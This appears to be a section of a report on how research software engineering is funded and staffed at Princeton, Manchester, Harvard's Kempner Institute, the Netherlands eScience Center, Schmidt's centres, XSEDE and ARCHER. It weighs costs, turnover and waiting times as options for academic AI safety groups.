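Princeton had trouble keeping its engineers at first. It had only one level of engineer until 2020 and two after that, so senior engineers could rise further only by becoming directors. In the five years before November 2022, six engineers left for outside employers, from a group that averaged fewer than nine members. In a 2021 poll, members named the lack of a career path as one of the main things to improve. The group also had money for at least ten more posts, and it would have been wasteful to recruit that many people into jobs that good engineers kept leaving.

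It therefore designed a career ladder with six levels: Associate, RSE I, RSE II, Senior, Lead and Principal. An associate may have no experience and works under close guidance, while a principal engineer needs at least 15 years' experience and helps PIs decide the research direction. From Lead upwards, engineers can manage up to three others or continue as technical specialists. The technical route matters because many good engineers don't want to manage people, and at most employers they would eventually have to.

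The group also hired consultants to compare each level with similar jobs elsewhere, and set new salary ranges at market rates. The new ranges made some existing engineers more expensive. In some cases the university had to contribute extra money, especially for engineers paid from grants, because a grant's budget does not rise when the university changes its pay scale.

The clearest benefit was faster hiring. Approving a new position had sometimes taken several months because university administrators did not know how to classify it. Now that each level has a standard job description, managers usually have to change less than 20% of the text, and approval takes weeks. The group thereby removed much of the delay that labs elsewhere turned to BERI to avoid.

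Cosden and colleagues also report that turnover fell from 70% to about 7%, but each figure covers a whole period, and the periods differ in length. Six departures in five years from a group of 8.7 is about 14% a year, and two departures in three years from a group of 28.8 is about 2% a year, so the annual rate fell about sixfold rather than tenfold. Cosden and colleagues doubt that the ladder was the only cause. Many members had only recently joined, and large technology companies were laying people off by then, so there were fewer jobs to leave for. Higher pay may also have mattered more than the new titles, but Princeton changed both at once, so nobody can separate their effects.

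The ladder also works less well for an engineer in a single lab. A project may not need or be able to pay for a more senior engineer, and it rarely has room for a second engineer for the first to manage. Someone who wants to lead a team may have to change projects, and the lab then loses the person who knows its code best. In a 2025 poll, members liked the new structure but still wanted clearer rules on promotion.

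### Manchester's pool and the gap between grants

Manchester organises its engineers more like a consulting firm. *Research Software Development & Management in Universities* (Katz, McHenry et al., 2019) compared Manchester's group with two American ones, at the University of Illinois and the University of Notre Dame. Each had roughly 20 to 25 members at the time. Manchester's 23 engineers took on projects lasting from a few days to several years, often working half-time on each. The group had found that an engineer who spends less than a day a week on a project is of little use to it. Its largest project had two full-time engineers for ten years, so the pool could also support long collaborations.

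The group charges researchers' grants for the engineers' time, a model called cost recovery. For projects on the university's own grants, it charges a day rate that covers salary, tax and pension. Outside funders also pay a share of the university's general costs, such as buildings. Neither kind of grant names a particular engineer. Manchester spreads the cost of the whole team across all its projects, so a manager can replace one engineer with another without new paperwork. When one project's plan changed from a mobile app to a website, the group swapped in a web developer at short notice, which would have been very difficult at Princeton.

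A pool still has to pay its engineers when one grant ends before the next begins. At Manchester, the university's IT department guarantees the salaries, so the engineers have permanent contracts that do not depend on any grant. The university also uses the overheads it collects from grants to pay them to teach courses and help its researchers with standard software. An engineer between projects presumably has plenty of this work to do.

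Notre Dame had no such guarantee. Its programmers were permanent employees too, but every salary came from grants, contracts and other collaborations, and the group charged researchers by the hour. Its managers avoided hiring anyone unless they were sure of six to eight months of funding. Grants tend to arrive late, and researchers then need programmers urgently, so this caution could leave the group short of staff when a project started. The hourly rate also included overheads, which made a programmer look expensive compared with a student or a postdoc.

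The Illinois group also relied on grants, but it handled gaps in funding by reusing its software. It looked for projects with similar needs, built general tools that several of them could use, and assigned each engineer two or at most three related projects. A large grant paid most of an engineer's salary, and smaller ones could pay for a quarter of a post. When one grant ended, the engineer could often move to another that used the same code. The group grew this way from three people to more than 20 in ten years. Engineers who created a popular tool had a steady supply of projects, which gave them considerable job security even without a guarantee from the university. A group of safety researchers could copy this approach if enough of them needed the same tools, though the tools would have to be more stable than most current AI research code.

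These pools give up some of the depth that Princeton values. Katz and colleagues warn that an engineer on a short project may never learn the research properly, while one who stays in a lab for years can become cut off from other engineers. Working on other people's projects can also be frustrating. Matthew Bluteau, an engineer in the UK Atomic Energy Authority's central team, writes in Better Scientific Software's *The Anatomy of a Central RSE Team* that he never truly owns a project and has less say over what he works on than he had as a researcher. But he enjoys the variety and clear deadlines, and he gained some independence by taking charge of the team's training courses, which the team can offer him because part of its funding is not tied to any project.

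### The Kempner Institute's engineers and their cluster

Princeton's and Manchester's engineers serve every subject from physics to the humanities. Harvard's Kempner Institute, founded with a gift from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Foundation, has a more specialised team. It studies intelligence in brains and machines, and its engineers know how to train large AI models and have the hardware to do it. John (2026), in *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard*, reports that an expansion that spring would bring the institute's cluster to 1,144 GPUs, about 14 times as many as the Center for AI Safety listed in its cluster in late 2025. A single project can reserve nearly 400 of the fastest chips without stopping everyone else's work.

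Max Shad, who leads the engineers, also led the design of the expanded cluster. He had seen that some projects need hundreds of GPUs for weeks and others need one for a few hours, so the cluster combines several kinds. A university that buys GPUs before looking for engineers can't draw on their experience when choosing what to buy.

The Kempner Institute's Research & Engineering team includes research engineers, research scientists, data specialists and project managers. In *Introducing the Kempner's Research & Engineering Team* (John, 2025), the institute's executive director, Elise Porter, compares the team to a Formula One crew, with the researchers driving the car and setting the race strategy. The team's members also do their own research, so it is less of a pure support team than the comparison suggests. There is little public information on how many engineers it has or what they cost.

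Getting an engineer's time is harder than the comparison implies. According to rules that the Kempner Institute approved in June 2024, the engineers' main duty is to provide tools and technology for the whole institute. They work on particular experiments mostly through "special projects", which need approval from the institute and more computing than Harvard's other clusters can freely provide. The rules set out different help for different people:

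| Who wants help | What the engineers provide |
|---|---|
| The institute's own faculty, fellows and students | Advice during office hours |
| An approved special project | Writing and reviewing code, managing data, planning the work |
| Affiliated Harvard faculty | Advice only |
| Faculty who have helped pay for the cluster | Help with a project, if they apply and can also pay towards the engineers' salaries |
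| Other Harvard faculty | Help only for a project the institute has selected, within set limits |
| Researchers elsewhere | None |

The smallest contribution to the cluster is $300,000, which a professor can spread over three years. That is $100,000 a year before any of an engineer's salary, so few professors will contribute just to get an engineer. The office hours are more accessible but short. The Kempner Institute's *Support and Troubleshooting* lists two one-hour sessions a week, which researchers book in advance. This is enough time to find out why a job keeps crashing, but not to build an experiment like the one at ETH Zürich.

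In 2026 the institute also offered other Harvard professors up to 64 GPUs for 30 days, or 1,920 GPU-days. That is somewhat less than Wang and colleagues used to train their attack on KataGo, and a researcher with only four GPUs would need 16 months to match it. The Kempner Institute required applicants to have working, tested code and to show that it already ran well on a quarter of the GPUs they wanted, which meant 16 for the full 64. It did not want exploratory projects, and the award included no money. These conditions are sensible for an expensive machine, since a bug could waste much of the month, but they exclude labs that need an engineer to get their code to that point and don't have one.

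Some of the team's work is public. The Kempner Institute's *KempnerForge* describes a program for training AI models. Researchers can go from a small trial to a run on many machines by changing one settings file. The program saves its progress and restarts automatically if the cluster interrupts the job. It can also record what a model computes at any layer, which is useful for interpretability research. Unlike NDIF, it is for models that researchers train themselves, so they can also study how a model's internals develop during training. Another of the team's tools, KempnerPulse, shows how busy each GPU is, so researchers can spot idle ones.

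The institute also requires special projects to release their data, code and trained models through its own public accounts, which the engineers continue to maintain after students graduate. John contrasts this with hiring outside consultants, whose work is tied to one grant and rarely helps other labs. But John writes for the institute, which may bias the comparison. Keeping code online also takes much less work than keeping it running, which the engineers could not do for every project without giving up most of their other work.

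### Working for the university or for an outsider

A university can offer engineers steadier work than BERI or FAR did. It has dozens of departments whose needs rise and fall at different times, and it can cover a salary for a few months when a grant ends. A non-profit would need large reserves to do the same. University engineers also have accounts on the university's machines from the start, and they are still on campus to answer questions about old code two years later. When the university pays half the cost, as Princeton often does, a funder can support more engineering with the same money.

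But these teams help only their own university's researchers, and a campus may have only one or two AI safety groups. At Princeton, such a group would compete with every other department for the approval of a committee that has no particular interest in AI risk. A non-profit can favour safety research and send the same engineer to Berkeley one year and Cambridge the next. It can also let engineers specialise in the methods that safety researchers use, while a pool like Manchester's needs people who can move between subjects.

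A non-profit also has more freedom in hiring, and FAR's terms were more flexible than Harvard's. In Harvard University's *Senior ML Research Engineer*, the Kempner Institute sought an experienced engineer at a fixed university salary grade and could not sponsor a visa. The engineer could work remotely part of the time, but only from certain American states. These limits matter in machine learning, where many of the best candidates come from abroad and companies also compete for them.

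A university team also takes a long time to build. Princeton took almost six years to reach 14 engineers, and the rapid growth that followed depended on money from the provost and the dean for research. A safety researcher at a university without a team can't wait that long, and may have to rely on an outside organisation or on the national competitions for engineers' time that exist in some countries.

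An outside funder may not need to create another organisation where a good team already exists. At Princeton, a safety lab could use a grant to pay an engineer's whole salary and have the engineer join the central group. The lab would choose the work, and the group would help recruit and supervise the engineer and find colleagues to review the code. In return, the lab would give up about 15% of the engineer's time.

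## Engineers' time awarded by competition

Researchers in the Netherlands can compete for engineers' time even if their own university has no engineering team. The Netherlands eScience Center, an independent foundation in Amsterdam, employs about 60 research software engineers, according to its *Calls for proposals*. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) and SURF, an IT cooperative for Dutch higher education and research, fund the Center, which opened in 2011. Winners of its competitions get engineers' labour and almost no cash, so they do not have to recruit anyone, but they cannot spend the award on another student or more GPUs. The calls are open to every discipline, so a Dutch AI safety group could apply.

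The engineers' jobs are more secure than those BERI or FAR offered. Joris van Eijnatten, then the Center's general director, reported in *National center of expertise for research software* (2022) that most of its engineers had doctorates and most had permanent contracts. The engineers could rise through six salary scales, similar to Princeton's six levels.

### From a short proposal to a working team

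The Netherlands eScience Center's main competition is the annual Open eScience Call. The Center's *Call for Collaboration in Innovative Technologies 2021* (2021) describes a related competition with room for two projects, one on making research data easier to find and combine and one on AI methods that learn from less data. Each project would get three person-years of engineers' time, spread over two to three years.

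Applicants first sent in a short "project proposition" by 6 May 2021. The Center checked that its engineers had the right skills and that the applicant's institution had promised to contribute a postdoctoral-level researcher for at least one day a week. If it received more than five times as many propositions as it could support (more than ten, since it had two projects to award), it could draw lots among the eligible ones. The lottery would come before any review of scientific merit, so the best project could lose, but its applicant would have written only a short document.

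The remaining applicants had until 2 September to write a full proposal. A panel of applied computer scientists and the Center's own experts scored each one, giving 34% of the marks for academic quality, 33% for impact, and 33% for reuse and sustainability, so an excellent experiment whose code nobody else needed would have scored badly. Princeton's committee, by comparison, treats easier maintenance as a secondary benefit. The panel worked through October and November, the Center's board made the final decision, and applicants learned the result in December. Projects had to start within six months, so an engineer might begin as late as June 2022, thirteen months after the proposition.

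Once a project starts, the applicant, other researchers and several engineers, including a lead engineer, form one team. Van Eijnatten said the engineers organised their own work, spent at least half their time at the researchers' location, and reported to one of the Center's programme managers. The manager tracks their hours and evaluates the project every year. The engineers also co-author papers, which BERI's proposal did not include for its contractors.

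A PI therefore has less control than one who hires an engineer with a grant, but also less managing to do. The researchers still have to contribute their own time. In the 2021 call, this was one day a week for three years (0.6 person-years), or one hour from the institution for every five from the Center.

### What an award is worth

For the 2024 Open eScience Call, Maastricht University Library gives a maximum award of €224,000, or about 2.3 person-years. The Center counted a person-year as 1,620 hours in 2021, which gives these prices:

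- €224,000 ÷ 2.3 person-years ≈ €97,000 per person-year
- €97,000 ÷ 1,620 hours ≈ €60 per hour

In 2021 the Center set aside 15% of each award for project management, meetings and the engineers' training, the same share that Princeton reserves. If it did so again in 2024, the largest award provided about 3,170 hours of direct work instead of 3,730, and each hour of direct work cost about €71.

Even that probably understates the cost to the funder. The Center's budget was about €9 million in early 2022, or €150,000 for each of 60 engineers. It also paid for programme managers, training courses and a fellowship scheme, some of which benefit researchers who never win an engineer's time. A fair comparison with a cash grant would use a figure between €97,000 and €150,000.

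The Center announced eight winners on 2 December 2024 (TU Delft, *eScience Center awards eight projects*, 2024). If all eight received the maximum, they shared about 18 person-years of engineers' time, less than a third of what 60 engineers work in a year. The rest presumably went to the Center's smaller competitions, training courses and other partnerships. Van Eijnatten had put the total at 15 to 20 larger projects a year.

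The Center ran the Open eScience Call again in 2025 and 2026 but does not seem to publish how many researchers apply. Two universities that run similar competitions publish their application numbers. The University of Groningen's *Grants awarded call Data Science 2018* (2018) reports 37 applications, three times as many as the year before, for seven awards of up to 450 hours each. In England, the University of Sheffield's *RSE Supported Projects* (2025) reports 26 applications in 2024 and 35 in 2025.

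Groningen paid for the help out of its own budget, so its numbers are weaker evidence of need than the bids at Princeton, where departments expected to pay half. However, the Center's 2024 call required applicants to spend half a day a week on the project for as long as it lasted, which should discourage anyone who only mildly wants an engineer.

### The conditions

The Center attaches conditions meant to make the software useful to other people. Applicants to the 2021 call were supposed to extend existing software, and to propose new software only if there was no viable alternative. The engineers would publish their code in a public repository from the start of the project, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. Each team also had to hold at least two workshops, at the Center's expense, and write a plan for sustaining the software.

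These terms would suit a safety group that wanted to add features to Inspect. They would suit the ETH Zürich experiment less well, although the datasets it converted to a common format might have qualified as a reusable product. Like Laude's open-source condition, they would be awkward for a group developing a new attack on AI safeguards, because the group would have to work in public from the start.

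Safety projects may also need skills that the engineers lack. The Center's listed expertise includes machine learning, text analysis and high-performance computing, but ILLC's *Open eScience Call 2026 (OEC 2026)*, a notice from the University of Amsterdam's logic institute, repeats the rule that a project's needs should match what the engineers already know. A non-profit that expected many requests from safety researchers could hire engineers with the relevant skills, but a national centre that serves astronomers, ecologists and historians has less reason to do so.

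The most ambitious condition Van Eijnatten listed was a letter committing the researcher's institution to the software's maintenance, adoption and further development. The institution is the right party to make this commitment because it will outlast both the project and the student who knows the code. The supporting documents for the 2022 call included a template for the letter. The Netherlands eScience Center's *Open eScience Call* (2023), for the 2024 round, lists a template for a software management plan but none for a letter. A plan is useful to the people who write it, but it does not oblige a university to pay anyone. The Center may have dropped the letter requirement or moved it into another document.

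### Who looks after the software afterwards

A Dutch advisory committee had foreseen this problem. In a document on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's site for official publications, it proposed that universities set up or strengthen "digital competence centres". These would take in software from finished projects, including projects by the eScience Center, and could maintain it. The committee recommended a one-off payment to establish the centres, but the software will need maintenance every year.

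To find out who does this work, the University of Groningen's competence centre and partners in Delft and Amsterdam later sent a 26-question survey to people who develop research software in the natural and engineering sciences. *Financial Aspects of Sustainable Research Software* (Beygu, 2025) reports that maintenance took the smallest share of respondents' working time and that hardly anyone had a formal budget for it. When money was available, it was usually used to reassign existing staff. Otherwise, whoever was available did the maintenance, often a doctoral student or postdoc whose contract did not mention it. Many people worked on software without designated funding or in their spare time. Respondents named the Center among the funders they depended on.

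Beygu's team had trouble finding the right people to survey, and people who care about neglected software were probably the most likely to answer. A competence centre also stands to gain if funders spend more on maintenance. But the result is still a problem for the Dutch plan, because it comes from one of the centres that were supposed to take on the software. A university can sincerely promise to maintain a program but leave the work to a student who is about to graduate.

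It is unclear whether this has ruined much of the Center's own software. The closest thing to an external evaluation is *Evaluation of investments in digital research infrastructure* (2024), by the Dutch research consultancy Dialogic. It describes a review, carried out in autumn 2022, of a national plan that funded the Center, a supercomputer and the competence centres. Dialogic found that the partners cooperated well and that researchers appreciated the results. It also found that the Center, SURF and the competence centres were all supporting researchers in parallel, and recommended that they prevent overlap and decide more clearly what to monitor. NWO's board promised to act on monitoring immediately. Dialogic's summary has no findings on what happened to software after its project ended.

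Findings on research software in general are mixed. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) found that British academics report far less software than other kinds of research output, and warned that a lack of funding after a project ends favours tools that meet only immediate needs. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) reached the more hopeful conclusion in its title after compiling a catalogue of maintained scientific software. Such a catalogue probably misses the programs a funder should worry about, which are those that never attracted a user outside their first lab.

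The Center could settle much of this itself, for far less than the cost of a single award. It runs a public Research Software Directory that collects data on its software from GitHub and other services, including signs of reuse. For every project that ended at least three years ago, someone could check whether the code still installs, who last changed it and whether anyone outside the original team uses it.

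In 2026 the Center and Open Science NL, a Dutch body that promotes open research, held a separate competition for existing software. Research Connect's *Open Science NL* lists awards of engineers' time worth up to €250,000, slightly more than the largest award in the 2024 open call. Applicants could propose to adapt a program for new fields, improve its quality or build a community around it. All three could help software survive, especially a community, which might share the upkeep. But each award supports a project with an end date, so a team that only wanted bugs fixed for the next five years would struggle to write a winning proposal.

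### Schmidt's university centres

A funder can also pay universities to build engineering teams and then influence what those teams work on. Schmidt Futures (2022), the philanthropic organisation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced the Virtual Institute for Scientific Software in January 2022. The institute is a network of engineering centres at Cambridge, Georgia Tech, Johns Hopkins and the University of Washington. The four centres were to receive $2 million a year each for five years, $40 million in total, according to GeekWire's *University of Washington joins $40M campaign to enlist more software engineers*.

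Washington planned to hire seven engineers, two of them in leadership posts, plus several data scientists and designers. If the money had paid for the engineers alone, it would have come to about $286,000 each. The centre's leaders told GeekWire that a survey of their university had found demand for more than 35 engineers, and that researchers already had the money to pay for them. They said the university had lacked a unit where such engineers would have colleagues and a career path. The leaders had an interest in saying this, because they had just won a grant to create one. Still, if they were right, cash grants to individual labs would have done little for researchers who could already pay for engineers.

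The universities choose their own engineers and run the projects independently, but Schmidt Futures said it would "manage the sourcing of the projects". The centres were to work closely with the funder's other research networks, which at the time covered earth science and astrophysics. Cambridge's centre, for example, would build software for climate modelling teams that Schmidt Futures already funded. Other professors might get help too, but the announcement described no open call. ARIA's arrangement with Open Athena is similar.

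This arrangement saves time because nobody has to run a second competition, and it lets engineers specialise. A safety funder could do the same by placing a team at one university and assigning the engineers to researchers it supports there and elsewhere. Researchers the funder doesn't support would get little from the team.

Schmidt Sciences, a related philanthropic organisation, now runs the network. Its page on the *Virtual Institute for Scientific Software* still described the centres as supported in July 2026, and its *Scientific Outputs* page lists a February 2026 piece from Washington's centre on a tool for making research software reproducible. The first five years, counted from the announcement, end in January 2027. Schmidt Sciences does not appear to have announced what happens then. The four universities may have to find $8 million a year between them or let go of the engineers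 who know the software best.

### Fair selection and a nine-month wait

Open competition is most valuable to researchers without connections. FAR.AI's grants went to people whom trusted experts nominated, and Open Athena approached Marin. The Center, by contrast, publishes its criteria and their weights, and NWO supervises the procedure and has rules on conflicts of interest. Eligibility has also widened. The 2021 technology call generally required a permanent contract, but the 2024 open call required only a contract lasting as long as the project, so some postdocs could apply, though doctoral students still could not apply in their own names.

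Outside reviewers can also spot a plan that will not work, or a tool that someone has already built. Having the Center's own staff on the panel makes it less independent, but somebody has to judge whether the engineers can do the job.

The Center intended its procedure to be "as light-weight as possible", but in the 2024 call, 279 days passed between the deadline for propositions and the announcement of the winners, whose projects started the following year. Dutch researchers had already complained about applications. Research Professional News' *Dutch science funder NWO slammed for low success rates* reports that an evaluation of NWO for 2016 to 2019 found that too many researchers faced complex procedures and oversubscribed programmes.

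A nine-month wait for an engineer may hardly matter to an astronomer planning software for a telescope. Leading AI models can change within weeks, so a safety researcher would probably have to replace the models named in the proposal before the engineer arrived. Switching models is usually only a nuisance, but it would be worse if another group published the answer first. The delay does less harm to shared tools, which the Center's criteria favour and which need to work with next year's models anyway.

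The wait is also less of a drawback when compared with the wait for a cash grant. A PI who wins cash has usually waited months for the decision too, and may then need nine more months to fill the post, whereas the Center's engineers are already on the payroll. BERI could still have someone at work much sooner than either route allows, if it had money available.

A safety funder could shorten the wait without giving up open applications. The Netherlands eScience Center's 2021 timetable allowed almost four months for writing full proposals and another three for assessing them, which is a lot for a small award. That year the Center also offered social scientists three months of engineers' time through a procedure that its *Open ODISSEI eScience Call* describes as light-weight. Three months would be enough to adapt an existing test or get a training program running on a new cluster.

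For larger awards, reviewers could choose a lab instead of an experiment. The lab would win an engineer for two years and decide every few months what the engineer should build, as Princeton's departments do. Reviewers would have to rely more on the lab's past work, which would make it harder for newcomers to win.

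## Expert help for supercomputer users: XSEDE and ARCHER

National supercomputers come with experts who help researchers use them. A supercomputer is made of thousands of smaller computers, called nodes, joined by a fast network. A program runs well on it only if the nodes share the work evenly and spend little time waiting for one another. A lot of academic code is first written on a desktop computer and then extended by students, so it can waste much of a supercomputer's capacity. If an expert halves the time such a program takes to run, the machine time saved can go to more research and can be worth more than the expert's pay.

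This argument for paying engineers is unusual because it doesn't require anyone to judge how good the research is. It also gives whoever pays for the machine a reason to pay for the engineer. A student has less reason to do the work, because other users of the machine may get many of the hours saved.

### How a researcher got an expert from XSEDE

The Extreme Science and Engineering Discovery Environment (XSEDE) coordinated access to US research supercomputers from July 2011 to August 2022. The National Science Foundation (NSF) spent about $23 million a year on it. *Use of accounting concepts to study research* (Stewart, Costa and colleagues, 2023) lists 15 supercomputers and clusters and one cloud system that XSEDE supported. Universities and supercomputer centres ran the machines, while XSEDE handled applications, training and user support. It resolved ordinary support requests in an average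 of about 15 hours, according to HPCwire's *A Farewell to XSEDE* (2022). Problems that needed months of work went to its Extended Collaborative Support Service (ECSS).

A PI could ask for an expert when applying for computer time, or ask later to add one to an existing award. Indiana University's *About the XSEDE Extended Collaborative Support Service* explains that the PI had to submit a formal justification in either case. XSEDE reviewed these requests much as it reviewed requests for computer time, and successful applicants paid nothing. The experts then worked with the PI's group, often modifying its software to run on a new kind of processor.

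A project typically got several months of staff time. Stewart, Wernert and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, give the service a budget of $7.4 million for about 36 full-time equivalents in 2014–15. XSEDE's evaluators counted 65 projects that year. If the staff had worked only on those projects, each would have received about six and a half person-months, at a cost of $114,000. The true average was probably lower, because the staff also did outreach.

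Most of the experts worked for XSEDE part-time and also worked at a university or supercomputer centre. XSEDE could therefore pay for a fraction of a specialist's time and cover more specialities than any one university could afford. This also reduced the problem Manchester's pool has between grants, since an expert whose XSEDE project ended still had a job at their own institution.

At a panel discussion, Robert Sinkovits of the San Diego Supercomputer Center described how the service managed its projects. HPC-SIG's *Exchanging Best Practices in Supporting Computational and Data-Intensive Research* lists his best practices, which included work plans, reporting and an exit interview for each project. The note-taker, writing for a British group, was unsure whether anyone was doing such interviews. A work plan is especially useful when the help is free, because without one the researcher has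 little reason to say when the job is finished.

### What users said the help was worth

*Cyberinfrastructure value* (Chityala, Costa and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers how important the service had been to their funded work. Of the 175 who had used it, 106 (61%) called it important or very important. That is a respectable share, but the other 39% did not call it important, even though the help was free and they had justified it in writing.

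Estimates of time saved are harder to interpret. In the survey behind the 2018 report, 64 researchers said they had received the service's help, and 44 ticked a box saying that the work would have been impossible without it. The survey also asked how many hours the work would have taken without that help. The largest answer was 999,999 hours, about 500 years of full-time work. Answers like this raised the average to 18,539 hours, more than nine years, so it is useless.

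The exit interviews produced better data. XSEDE staff asked each PI how many person-months the group would have needed to reach the same stage alone. When PIs named more than 24 months or said they could not have done it at all, Stewart and colleagues counted the answer as 24 months. They priced the months at the average national salary for a computational scientist plus benefits, about $170,000 a year in 2014–15. That was less than the $207,000 that one of the service's own staff cost.

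Those are cautious choices, but the estimates have other weaknesses. Over seven years, the evaluators had answers for 159 of 397 projects, or 40%. Their totals are close to the average answer multiplied by the total number of projects, so they seem to have assumed that the other projects saved just as much on average. The average saving implied by their prices jumped from under nine months in 2014–15 to over seventeen the next year. The estimated value of the help barely exceeded the service's budget in 2014–15 and was about double the budget the next year. The first average came from only 12 interviews, which is a likelier reason for the jump than the service becoming twice as good in a year.

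Stewart and colleagues defend the answers by pointing out that PIs estimate effort whenever they write a grant proposal. But PIs write proposals about work they understand, and these PIs had asked for an expert because they lacked the skill. They were also answering the organisation that had just helped them for free.

### XSEDE's return on investment and the LIGO project

The same study estimated the return on XSEDE as a whole by comparing the market price of its services with XSEDE's spending. The conservative estimate was $1.87 of services for every dollar spent, and the "best available" estimate was $3.24. Much of the difference comes from the price assigned to expert time. The higher estimate used $250 an hour, or $500,000 a year, which raised the average annual value of the consulting from $12.8 million to $34.5 million from the same PI responses.

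In 2013, LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves directly, realised that it did not have enough computers to analyse its data. Its leaders estimated that new equipment would cost about $75 million, but the NSF would not pay for it and sent LIGO to XSEDE instead. Staff from both organisations improved the software and the way LIGO organised its computing, and LIGO completed the analysis without buying more machines. Stewart and colleagues credited XSEDE with half the avoided cost, $37.5 million, which would have funded the whole consulting service for five years.

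Without this credit, XSEDE's conservative return for 2014–15 falls from 2.40 to 0.99, and its seven-year return falls from 1.87 to 1.61. The saving is plausible, because LIGO had a known amount of data to analyse and a price for the alternative. However, the NSF had already refused to spend the $75 million, so LIGO might have done less science instead of getting more computers. One leader from each side co-wrote the study, and they agreed between themselves to split the credit equally.

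Many of the evaluators worked for XSEDE, which began funding Indiana University's study in 2019. They say that a 2015 version of the evaluation helped persuade the NSF not to break XSEDE up. When XSEDE closed in 2022, the NSF replaced it with ACCESS, which Stewart and colleagues expected to have a very similar structure. Some long-running consulting projects had finished because XSEDE was about to close, which increased the value the evaluators recorded for XSEDE's last full year in the study.

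### Britain's calls for software projects

Britain's national supercomputer, ARCHER, opened at the University of Edinburgh in 2013, and ARCHER2 replaced it in 2021. The university's supercomputing centre, EPCC, has run a competition for both machines called embedded Computational Science and Engineering (eCSE). Winners get money to pay people to improve software. This funding is more flexible than the in-kind awards of the Netherlands eScience Center, because applicants can choose where the engineer comes from.

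A project on ARCHER2 could receive up to 12 months of one person's work, which could be spread over a longer period or split among several people. ARCHER2 (2022) gives the example of a postdoc who knows the science working with an engineer from the ARCHER2 support team who focuses on making the code run well on the machine. The engineer could also come from another British university, or one person could do everything. A PI could therefore use the award to keep a good postdoc and give them engineering experience. The award is close to a cash grant that must be spent on software work.

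EPCC's *Better software, better science* reported that the first ten calls on the original ARCHER drew 160 proposals, of which 78 won a total of 797 person-months. The programme later stopped taking applications for two years. When it reopened for ARCHER2 in 2020, it received 25 proposals, more than in any of the 13 earlier calls (Johnson 2020, *ARCHER2 eCSE update*). The call opened in May and closed in early July, and the proposals went to an expert panel in August. The Dutch competition took about nine months from the first deadline to a decision.

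The main evidence of the programme's value is the machine time it saved. EPCC's *eCSE programme* (2018) put the cost of 100 projects on ARCHER at around £6 million and the benefit reported so far at around £21 million. The benefit had risen to £24.5 million by December 2018, according to *The impact of EPSRC's investments in High Performance Computing infrastructure* (2019), an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics for the research council that funded most of the programme. That is about £4 for every £1 spent, although only 91 projects had contributed to the total. EPCC supplied the data and had an interest in the result, but a program's running time is much easier to check than a PI's guess about how long a job would have taken.

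*The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (Herr, 2025) counts 93 projects and 1,114 person-months of work, or 12 months per project, but says the savings are "not currently quantified" because measuring them takes too much effort. At the earlier programme's cost per person-month, adjusted for inflation, those projects would have cost more than £8 million. At that level of spending, even a rough check of the savings from the ten most heavily used programs would be worthwhile.

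### One speed-up in machine hours and money

A project on HECToR, the British supercomputer before ARCHER, shows how these savings work. Engineers spent six person-months on NEMO, a program that simulates the ocean, and made it 25% faster in the cases that mattered to its users. Scientific Computing World reports that this saved the project $600,000 in computing. There isn't enough public detail to reconstruct HECToR's prices, but ARCHER2's costs can show how much a program has to run before the same speed-up pays for itself:

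1. A program that is 25% faster needs 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%, of its former time, so it saves 20% of the machine hours. The $600,000 saving therefore implies about $3 million of computing at the old speed.
2. ARCHER2 has 5,860 nodes, according to ARCHER2's *technical reports*. Running all year, they supply about 51 million node-hours.
3. Herr puts the cost of the service at £99.6 million over five years. That is 38.8p per node-hour if every node is always busy, and more if some are idle.
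4. The original eCSE projects cost about £60,000 each and averaged about ten person-months. At that rate, six person-months would cost roughly £45,000 in 2025 prices.
5. £45,000 is the price of about 116,000 node-hours. To save that many at 20%, the old program would have had to use about 580,000 node-hours, or just over 1% of ARCHER2 for a year.

In general, if a program would have used H hours at price p, and an engineer who costs C makes it s times as fast, the net saving is:

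H × (1 − 1/s) × p − C

The engineer can measure s in an afternoon but has to forecast H. The forecast is fairly safe for NEMO, because oceanographers have used it for years and still run it on ARCHER2. A doctoral student's program might also become 25% faster but never run again after the thesis.

The freed hours also have to go to someone who needs them, which is reasonable to assume for most national machines. Requests for XSEDE's computer time were several times what was available, and ARCHER2's *SP Report 4Q25* says that use of the machine remained high even over the Christmas holiday. But nobody gets money back, because the government has already paid for the machine. Researchers get more computing for the same budget, and the price per hour is only a way to estimate what the extra computing is worth.

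Some of the best projects save no machine time, so measuring those savings misses their main benefit. In one, a team rewrote uDALES, which simulates air quality in cities, so that it could use up to 130,000 processor cores at once. ARCHER2's *Chemistry and Materials* says this made longer simulations possible. Another project moved a program for modelling bones from a desktop computer to ARCHER, which presumably increased the use of ARCHER.

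### How far this applies to AI experiments

Academic AI safety researchers have a strong reason to use their GPUs well because they have so few. People consulted by London Economics repeatedly said that Britain's supercomputing software was so good partly because machine time was scarce. But a small lab has less machine time to save. If an engineer made all its programs 25% faster, a lab with four GPUs would get as much done as one with five. Running a fifth GPU all year at an illustrative $2 an hour costs about $17,500, which would pay for about seven weeks of an engineer's work at the $125,000 a year used earlier.

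A larger improvement could change the result. BlueDot's hypothetical engineer raised a GPU's use from 30% to 90%, which would give the same lab the equivalent of eight extra chips, worth about $140,000 a year. But once the engineer has fixed the worst problems, there is much less left to gain. This favours moving an expert between groups every few months, as XSEDE did, over creating a permanent post in each lab.

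The case is stronger on a shared cluster. On the 80 GPUs that the Center for AI Safety listed in 2025, a 25% improvement would be worth 20 extra chips, or about $350,000 a year, enough to pay nearly three engineers. The engineers would have to speed up most of what the cluster's users run, which is difficult if every group writes its own code and abandons it after the paper. They would do better to start with software that many experiments share, such as the programs that train models or generate answers for a test.

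Britain has begun to pay for some work on GPUs, and 12 of the 93 ARCHER2 projects adapted software to run on them. ARCHER2's *GPU eCSE software development calls* lists two calls in 2024 that were open to every field the national research funders support. The scheme covers software for the country's AI computing services, so a safety group could have applied, but the page lists no later calls.

But speed was only part of the problem in the ETH Zürich experiment, where a mistake in the training format or the grading could have spoiled the results. An engineer who finds such a mistake may increase GPU use, because the group has to rerun the experiment, and this would count as a loss by the measure used for ARCHER.

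## Statisticians and trials units in medical research

In medical research, a large part of a specialist's job is to catch and prevent such mistakes. Medicine has also long supplied investigators with specialists. *A paediatrician's guide to clinical trials units* dates the first British unit to run clinical trials, the Tuberculosis Research Unit, to 1948.

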